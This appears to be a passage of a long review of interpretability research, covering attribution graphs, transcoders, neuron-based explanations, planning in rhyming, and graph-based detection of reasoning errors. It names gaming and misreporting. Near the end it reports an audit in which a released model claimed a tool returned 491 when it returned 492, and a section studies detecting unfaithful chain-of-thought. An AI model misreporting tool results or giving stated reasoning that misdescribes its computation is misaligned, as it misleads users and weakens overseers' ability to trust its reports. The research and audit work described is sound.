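| first | (1, 0) | 3 | 1.2 |
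| first | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| second | (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | 0.8 |
| second | (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.4 |

One graph has a single cause and the other has two, but both add up to 1.2. They are also consistent with each other on every intervention, because removing a diagonal feature is a different change from removing a feature along an axis. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that much of the variation between seeds is of this kind. Features that don't reappear in a new training run still tend to lie in a small region of activation space that does reappear.

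Labels can make the two explanations conflict again. Suppose an analyst labels the feature along the first axis "Texas" and reports that Texas was the only cause. Someone with the second graph may find no Texas feature. The two would have to compare their predictions about a change that both can describe, such as replacing the Dallas prompt's activations with the Oakland prompt's.

Mahale's claims about early and late layers are harder to classify. Early and late layers could both take part in the task, in which case each circuit would be part of a larger one. But each circuit is supposed to do the task without the rest of the model, and the circuits succeed on different prompts, so they differ in more than the names of their parts.

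### Reporting the uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional situations in the photographs, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

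Under this proposal, researchers first state which questions about the model an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then an average over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(model's answer to q, answer according to e)

where D measures the difference between two answers. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer everything correctly, as the interventions on A and B did.

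The paper also recommends running the same method on networks with random weights. With B random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

In one test, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT better than chance. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomised versions of BERT. The activations contained information about sentiment, but this wasn't evidence that training had taught BERT to compute it. Attribution graphs need a similar check, because sparse autoencoders find interpretable-looking features even in transformers with random weights.

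Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of an estimate. Their method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, searches for a circuit in what remains and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the component appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits. If each example has a probability p of being deleted, the result provably stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

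r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. With larger datasets, it can cover more changes. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit for GPT-2 Small had 13% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the circuit found by the ordinary method. Both circuits got every test prompt right.

A stable circuit may still not be unique. In the example with two copying nodes, a method that always picks A because it comes first would pass certification easily, and so would one that always picks B. The guarantee also assumes a fixed search method and settings, which Mahale found matter a great deal. The guarantee doesn't apply to a graph of a single prompt, because there is no dataset to delete examples from. We could do something similar by retraining the transcoder many times and keeping only the steps that recur,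 but the proof would not apply.

### Is there a single true explanation?

Some philosophers of science accept several explanations of the same thing if they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels. Méloux and colleagues do not dispute this, and deliberately looked for explanations with the same purpose and level. They also consider a more permissive view, on which even rival explanations are acceptable if they help us predict and control the model. For example, physicists get identical predictions from the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, although the two start from different basic quantities.

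Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can generalise to new inputs only because training has built structure into it, and that this structure already contains an explanation of the network's behaviour. They call the idealised version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. They define explanatory faithfulness as how close an explanation comes to the ur-explanation.

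They also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has and what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Their different explanations can still describe the same underlying structure, just as different useful maps can describe the same city.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that even if there is one true algorithm, researchers can recover it only if their evidence rules out the alternatives. This seems right, and it moves the dispute from whether a true explanation exists to which tests could find it. Preferring the simpler explanation won't always be enough, as the tie between A and B shows.

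The XOR network suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. The activation of p has three levels and falls as more inputs become true, and this is the only correct account of how it depends on the inputs. The rival readings appeared only when researchers forced those levels into two values. Nobody disputes that the complete printout of a run is unique in the same sense. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a unique explanation that is also short enough to understand, and shortening the account introduces the alternatives.

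## The choice of units and the level of description

To shorten the printout of a run, researchers have to choose units to describe it in. They could describe the Dallas run accurately in terms of neurons, transcoder features, groups of features, or positions on a curve in activation space. To explain why the model answered Austin and not Sacramento, we want a unit about as specific as a single US state. A feature for "Texas in legal text" is narrower than we need, and one for "places in America" is too broad because it would be just as active if the prompt were about Oakland.

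Size is one consideration in choosing units. A unit is also more useful if it plays the same role on other prompts, and we want to know whether it exists in the model or only in the transcoder.

### Features that are too narrow

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features were even less general in larger transcoders.

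Where a small transcoder has one feature for a concept, a larger one has several for its special cases. This is called feature splitting. Each feature may make sense on its own, but someone who wants to explain the output often doesn't care about the distinctions between them. A smaller transcoder would have broader features, but it would also leave more of the computation in error nodes.

Splitting can lead to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose the model represents New York with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for US cities and one for New York. Two features, each with an activation of 1, could write these directions separately. Without the tanh, their sparsity penalty would be 2, while a single New York feature that writes both directions would have a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore favours the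 single feature, and the general one stays inactive on New York. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

An attribution graph for a prompt about New York would then have no node for US cities, but a graph for Chicago would have one. We might conclude that the model treats the two cities differently, although only the transcoder does. Similarly, a Dallas feature that also wrote the direction for Texas could hide the intermediate step in the Dallas graph.

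Ameisen and colleagues mostly work around the problem by grouping features into supernodes by hand. They think a lasting solution needs a hierarchy that includes both broad and narrow features. Other researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders for this purpose, as well as methods that combine related features after training.

### A helix or a lookup table

A pattern can also be missed in a set of units because no single unit shows it. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition by starting from the vectors that language models use to represent numbers. They found that these vectors lie roughly on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to a number turns its position by 36°, so the position depends only on the last digit.

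A model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the last digits are at 6 × 36° = 216° and 9 × 36° = 324° on a circle of ten 36° steps. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, or five steps, so the sum ends in 5. Doing the same on other circles and combining the results narrows the answer to 95.

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows lookup-table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but no circles. In their August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

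The two accounts don't have to conflict, because a lookup feature can be built from the circles. Let k be the difference between a number's last digit and 6, and let

r(k) = cos(36°k) + cos(72°k) + ½ cos(180°k)

The three terms come from the circles with periods 10, 5 and 2, and a feature can calculate their sum with fixed weights. The sum is 2.5 for k = 0 and at most about 0.6 for every other digit. If the feature adds the same quantity for the second number, centred on 9 instead of 6, its input is 5 for 36 + 59 and at most about 3.1 if either last digit is different. With a threshold of 4, this is a lookup feature for 6 and 9.

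A full set of such features would have 100, one for each pair of digits. If each feature writes the position of its sum on an output circle, together they add angles. The model would then carry out the addition with the lookup table, and the helix would be a shorter description of the result.

There is some evidence that transcoders can contain the periodic structure even if we can't see it in the graph of a single sum. Ameisen and colleagues note that several of their important features respond to similar addition problems as neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with thresholded sums of waves. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, which fall into groups with different periods. Building on that study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found matching features in three transcoders. Ablating their contributions lowered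 the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The helix is also an incomplete account, because the circles can't describe the features in the addition graphs that respond to numbers starting with 9 or 95.

Taken strictly, the two accounts make different predictions about some interventions:

| Change to the model | If it only adds angles | If it only looks up pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|
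| remove the part that responds to 6 and 9 | no pair of digits suffers much more than the others | 36 + 59 and 16 + 49 go wrong, but 17 + 48 doesn't |
| remove the circle with period 2 | the model confuses odd and even answers on all sums | no particular pattern |
| move 36 halfway towards 37 on every circle | the last digit is halfway between 5 and 6 | no entry matches, so the last digit is lost |

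A lookup table built from circles could give the same result as the lookup table in the first row and a result similar to the helix's in the second. In the third row, its result depends on the threshold at which features become active. After the half step, the 6-and-9 feature and the 7-and-9 feature each receive an input of about 4.3. If the threshold is 4, both are active and the answer lies between 5 and 6, but if it is 4.5, neither is active.

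I think the lookup-feature and helix accounts probably describe one computation at two levels, though the main studies used different models. The lookup feature is more useful for explaining why the model answered 95 and not 94, because that feature was active in this run and we can remove it. The helix is better for explaining why the same model can also add 16 and 49.

### Reconstruction and replacement

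The simplest way to avoid a transcoder's choice of units is to use the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried this by setting neurons with activations below a threshold to zero, over a range of thresholds, and comparing the results with those of transcoders. Their measures included how interpretable the units were, how well the units reproduced the model, and how complete the graphs were. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on every measure, and both did much better than the thresholded neurons.

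In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* revisited this result. Most current models have gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(x · gate) × (x · up)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so its output can point along its output vector w or in the opposite direction. The paper therefore treats each neuron as two units, one for each sign. It keeps only the most active units at each token, and about 50 per layer is reasonable.

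It scores reconstruction of a layer's output by the fraction of variance that the units fail to explain. For replacement, it puts the units in place of the model's MLP layers and calculates the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The two scores can disagree because later layers don't use everything in a layer's output. Suppose the correct output is (3, 4), and later layers use only the first number. An approximation of (2, 4) has a squared error of 1, while (3, 0) has a squared error of 16. But only (3, 0) leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

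On Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons did badly on both measures without any correction, which agrees with the 2025 result. Their reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average output. With the linear correction mentioned earlier, a single trained matrix per layer, they beat transcoders at replacement but not at reconstruction. The same held for other models.

The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence, while standard transcoder training aims only at reconstruction and sparsity. Still, a fixed matrix can't add information that the remaining neurons lack, so those neurons must already contain most of what the model needs for its predictions.

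### Neurons in disguise

The same paper examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It calls a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, such features made up between 58% and 83% of all feature activations, and the share was highest in the largest model. Many of the features people read in the late part of a graph may therefore correspond to single neurons.

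The neuron features also best match how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

Training may only weakly determine the other features. In one type of transcoder, many of them stayed close to their random starting directions. Starting the encoders at the directions of neurons instead raised the share of features resembling a neuron from 11% to 92%, using a looser cutoff of 0.5, and the transcoder reached the same loss. Very different sets of features can therefore achieve the same loss.

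But transcoders do find some things that single neurons don't represent. The researchers looked for a unit for each of 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. The researchers aren't sure that the model itself represents all such features.

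### How many jobs does a neuron have?

If most neurons have several unrelated functions, a graph made of neurons will be hard to read, however accurate it is. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, argues that most neurons don't have several unrelated functions. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) had one main function, and another 7% had two related functions. About 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

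Cammarata proposes an explanation other than superposition for why a neuron responds to apparently unrelated things. On this account, a neuron extends during training to neighbouring cases, and then to neighbours of those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron for cats and cars from *Zoom In* also seems less arbitrary on this view, since Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

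The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. These could be one broad job or several narrow ones, and counting only strong activations makes the neuron look simpler. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood.

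Tigges, Kowal and colleagues provide more systematic evidence in a companion study from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero in each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

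They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "Tornado".

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The accuracy test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. Telling a text about Colorado from one about Utah would be a stricter test.

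*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also came out in November, from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It covers what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

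In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons activate on unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. Whether "John" counts as one concept depends on the question. Treating it as one is enough to explain why the model said "John" and not "Luke", but not to determine whether the model was representing the apostle.

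Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a method that translates a vector inside the model into words that the vector tends to make more likely later. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions, and Anthropic reported in October that some positions add a lot of noise to this average. The 1% figure depends on these readings, so errors in them would make it less reliable.

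They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This would make neurons easier to compare across layers than earlier work had suggested. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

### The number of neurons per token

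Even if each neuron is easy to describe, there may be too many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied to Goodfire's study by running a similar test on 23 open models. The test measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%:

| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
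| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Goodfire's model also looks less sparse if one includes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

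The router may also account for some of the simplicity. An expert's neurons look selective when measured only on the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on the model Goodfire studied.

For comparison, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token. The two numbers measure different things, because the transcoder left a substantial error and the neuron counts come from a stricter test. The neurons must also preserve the model's predictions in general, while a graph needs only the neurons that affected one output. There can be far fewer of these, as Arora and colleagues found when they needed only a hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement.

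### When the nodes are the model's own parts

Using neurons as nodes removes one source of unfaithfulness, the transcoder, which could memorise a sentence or skip a step. Which units appear also no longer depends on a random seed, and an intervention acts directly on a part of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as adding one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, so what it writes to the residual stream is unambiguous.

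However, the edges in neuron graphs are less exact. A transcoder feature's input is a sum, so each source has a definite share of it. But a gated neuron's activation is a product. If the gate contributes a factor of 2 and the other reading a factor of 3, the activation is 6. Setting either factor to 0 would make the activation 0, so each seems responsible for all 6. Neuron graphs therefore use relevance patching, which divides such results among their inputs by fixed rules. As a result, a graph made entirely of real parts could still misstate how much one part affected another.

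Interference may also remain. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Neurons communicate through the residual stream, so the connection between two neurons could be meaningless even if each has one clear function.

Error nodes also reappear when we keep only a readable number of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured replacement scores with 10 to 100 active units per token. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons in this range, but transcoders with a fixed number of active features did not.

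Using neurons doesn't make labelling automatic either. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across their whole activation range they were harder. A label can also miss the relevant part of that range. The automatic description of the "John" neuron covers only the cases where it activates, and doesn't mention "John". If three neurons together represent "red", an analyst has to group them, and has as much freedom in doing so as in grouping features.

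Using neurons as the units also leaves open whether to describe addition as a lookup table or a helix. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work on both sides. One team found neurons that apply rules of thumb, such as detecting whether a number falls in a certain range. Another found that arithmetic neurons form groups with different periods. Both teams studied the model's own neurons, but they still had to decide which pattern among them to describe.

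## Whether the explanations predict and help to change behaviour

By a practical standard, an explanation is good if it lets a person predict what the model will do in new cases or change its behaviour as intended. Someone who only wants to know which sums a model will get wrong may not care whether a lookup table or a helix describes addition better. Lindsey and colleagues lean towards this standard. They compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries people make with it. They also treat the effects of interventions on the model's output as the most important check on a graph, because outputs are simple to interpret.

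A satisfactory explanation has to help people predict and change the model's behaviour more than a guess based on the prompt or a tool that takes less work would.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could write most of this line and choose a rhyming word only at the end, and the researchers expected to find this.

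In the graph for "rabbit", however, an important group of features is active at the line break, before the second line begins. Features for the sound of "it" activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the line, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

This graph is a good test of the practical standard because it implies results that someone who had read only the poem wouldn't expect. For example, changing the features at the line break, but not at a later token, should change the last word of the next line. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this change at one token after another, and it affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

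The planned word also influences the words that lead up to it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. With "green" activated, it followed "Boxes of books, a reader's delight" with "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", so the feature was evidently strong enough to override the rhyme. One of the published examples counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

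The 70% figure measures how well the researchers could control the ending, not how often the model plans by itself. They found no planned-word features in about half of the poems, so they had no such prediction to test there.

### Two conditions for planning

Earlier studies had claimed that models plan because a program could read future words from their activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that this is too easy. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, we could predict many of its future tokens from its activations, although the task needs no planning. They require an internal representation of a word to meet two conditions:

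- **Forward planning:** It causes the model to output that word later, and not just as the next token.
- **Backward planning:** It also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the token "Texas", and this may cause it to output "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" would be a natural next word whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably didn't cause the model to output "is", in which case the second condition isn't met.

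Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is about to output "accountant" should first output "an". All five models output "a" in over 80% of the cases where it was correct, but only the largest reached that rate for "an". The two smallest always output "a", the more common article.

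In the largest model's graph for this sentence, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely but had almost no effect on "a". The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so it depends partly on the intermediate features.

The graphs also suggested a way to correct the models' errors. Even models that usually failed had some of these planning features, and the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of them active when they got "an" wrong. Hanna and Ameisen therefore multiplied the features' activations by five on prompts where a model had failed. This greatly raised the probability of "an", while multiplying random active features didn't help. The explanation is a clear success by the practical standard, because it led to a change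 that worked.

Rhyming was harder. To avoid couplets that the models might have memorised, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme for about 60% of them. According to its graphs, it usually begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, attention heads copy features for the sound at the end of the first line.

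To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influence a word many tokens later.

If the models also planned backwards, the words they wrote during this intervention should have suited the new rhyme better than the original ones did. The researchers removed the last word from both versions and had the model finish each one, still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model succeeded about equally often with both. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the largest of the five models rarely plans several tokens ahead, although they found a few features that seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

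The finding that a model built a line of the "rabbit" poem around its rhyme therefore does not extend to Qwen-3, but this doesn't count against the explanation of the poem. A practical standard has to specify which new cases an explanation should cover, and for a single output the fairest cases are altered versions of the same run.

### Detecting errors from a graph's statistics

A graph can help to predict behaviour even if nobody reads it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for errors in chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They computed an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote and reduced it to statistics, such as the number of active features, their average activation and the density of connections. They then trained a classifier to identify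 wrong steps from these statistics.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for three kinds of problem, including when the classifier had trained on a different kind:

| Tested on | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three | Best method without graphs |
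|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logical expressions | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% | 58.8% |
| arithmetic | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| word problems | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% | 62.6% |

The classifier beat every other method on the kind of problem it had trained on. On a new kind, it did worse than a simple logit-based score in five of six cases, and worse than guessing in two of those five. Learning about errors in one task evidently helped it little in another.

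Even when the task stays the same, the classifier would be hard to use on word problems, because a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong steps would also flag about 80% of the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation for everyday checking, and present it as a scientific instrument.

The pattern of connections also contributed less than one might expect. Removing the statistics that describe it lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the statistics on features' activations and influence lowered the score to 88.3%.

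In one case, the classifier led to a repair. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 is 14, it multiplied by 7 too early and got 105. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the warning to a very active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying a feature that had been too weak. These two cases show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they would work.

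### Stated reasoning and failures of memory

A chain of thought can be correct and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect this by comparing the written reasoning with attribution graphs. To save computation, they trace only a few informative tokens in each sentence. One network turns the graphs into a sequence of vectors, and another turns the model's activations on the written sentences into a second sequence. The larger the distance between the two sequences, the more likely the method is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

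On logic questions, the method was right in 69.0% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the best alternative. On questions about common misconceptions, it was right in 78.0%, compared with 68.0% for Zhao and colleagues' classifier. On algebra and biology questions, it scored 77% in one subject and 78% in the other, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which. The best alternatives reached 73.7% for algebra and 70.2% for biology.

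A detector trained on biology questions did as well on logic questions as one trained on logic, but detectors transferred to or from algebra mostly kept less than half of their F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The method detects unfaithful reasoning but doesn't repair it.

It is also unclear what these scores measure. The correct answers are labels from people who could not see the model's computation and judged its reasoning by observable signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. Training then adjusts the distance to fit these labels, so a high score shows that the method agrees with the human judges.

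*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* studies assistants with a long-term memory, which use the model in three separate operations: extracting facts from a conversation, updating the stored facts, and reading them to answer a question. If the answer is wrong, a developer needs to know which operation failed. The paper traces circuits for each operation and selects 30 typical features from each. To diagnose a wrong answer, it switches off each group of features in turn during the final reading step and attributes the error to the operation whose features had the most effect on the answer.

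For Qwen-3 8B, this method identified the failed operation in 76.2% of 193 cases. A language model that read the full record of the assistant's actions was right in 73.1%, only six fewer cases. The labels are uncertain because they depend partly on another language model, which agreed with people 79% to 84% of the time. Without retraining, the method reached 68.3% and 72.5% on two other benchmarks.

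Attempts to improve the memory through the same circuits mostly failed. Multiplying the features for extracting and reading facts by five raised the share of facts recalled from 90.0% to 93.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 83.8% to 21.8% in the 4-billion model. In the 14-billion model, switching the features off raised the share from 92.2% to 96.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model needs them to recall facts.

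### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

A statistic can predict errors without having anything to do with their cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 hard steps and gets 100 of them wrong, and writes 1,000 easy steps and gets 10 wrong. Suppose also that hard steps always activate more features. A classifier that only counts active features then gives every hard step the same high score and every easy step the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

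(100/110) × (990/1,890) + ½ × [(100/110) × (900/1,890) + (10/110) × (990/1,890)] ≈ 0.72

This is slightly better than the 70.2% for word problems in Zhao and colleagues' study, although this classifier has no information about what went wrong. For arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues compared expressions with the same number of operations, and their classifier kept its lead. So the overall difficulty of the problem can't explain its success there, but some other property correlated with errors still could.

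The memory study has a similar gap, because its diagnostic examines only the model's final run. If the assistant failed to extract a fact, that mistake happened in an earlier run. The diagnostic may find a reliable sign of the mistake, but it doesn't trace the steps that led to the mistake.

Conversely, an accurate explanation may offer no practical way to change the model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* examined why Gemma-3-4B miscounts the fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. Features for hands activate features for "five" strongly enough to outweigh the evidence for "six". This explanation may well be correct, but a developer still wouldn't know from it how to make the model count properly without damaging its general knowledge of hands. The paper acknowledges that such circuits are difficult to use for improving models because of the amount of human work involved.

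Usefulness also depends on the alternatives. A more accurate error detector that needed less compute would make Zhao and colleagues' graphs less useful without making them any less true. Usefulness therefore can't replace the requirements that an explanation cite real causes and follow the model's own steps. It is still a valuable addition to them, because it is hard to predict the result of an intervention correctly with a false explanation, especially when the result is as unexpected as a change to "like" in the middle of a line.

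Some successful interventions provide less evidence about the original model than others. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that replacing features for Mars with features for Earth changed the model's description of a picture of Mars. But the experiment used transcoders in place of the model's MLP layers, so it tested the replacement model rather than the original.

### Comparison with simpler methods

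The main alternative to attribution graphs for detecting errors is the probe, a small classifier trained directly on a model's activations. Once trained, a linear probe needs little more than one dot product per prediction. By contrast, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that computing one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, and that collecting the data to interpret around 1,000 features took about 20 hours.

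Graphs did better than probes in the published comparisons. On arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues' two probes scored about 54%, barely above chance, while their graph-based classifier scored 92.5%. In the memory study, the probe was right in 67.4% of cases, 8.8 percentage points below the method that used circuits, even though the probe had the advantage of training on labelled failures.

These results don't settle whether the graphs are necessary. Zhao and colleagues' probes used the average activation over a whole step, which could obscure an error at a single token, while their graph-based classifier used transcoder features and the probability of the output. A fairer test would give a classifier the same features and probabilities but no edges. In the intervention experiments, Hanna and Ameisen used random features as a comparison, as did the memory study. This shows that the features they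 chose matter, but not that a graph is needed to find them.

Researchers can also combine probes and graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces attribution graphs back from a probe's score instead of a logit, for probes that detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The probe detects that the model represents a concept on a given prompt, and the graph shows which features made the concept detectable. This could help with behaviours that can't be reduced to a single word, such as a refusal. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest tracing back from a direction in activation space for such behaviours.

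The need for a single word seriously limits these explanations in practice. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026) collected 926 failures of small Qwen-3 models on standard tests of maths, coding, instruction following and work as an agent. They built graphs without transcoders by taking the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a correct one, then dividing it among the tokens and internal states that produced it. This takes little enough computation to use on prompts of over 12,000 tokens.

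Before they could analyse a failure, they had to find the token where the model went wrong and an alternative that would fix the failure. They found a clear pair for 41% of the maths failures and only 17% to 21% of the others. The attributions were informative for some of the failures they could analyse, but not all.

### An audit of a released model

Anthropic used attribution graphs in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), automated tests found that the model sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer.

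Features related to deception were active in this conversation, so the researchers asked whether the model had intended to deceive the user. An attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, a path from the tool's result promoted 492, but a stronger path from the model's earlier calculation promoted 491.

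Unlike a list of active features, the graph showed that the deception features were active after the model had written 491, so they can't have caused it to write that number. Anthropic concluded that the model inserted its own answer without intending to deceive, but then recognised the report as misleading. A second method, which translates activations into ordinary language, also indicated that the model associated the answer with deception after writing it.

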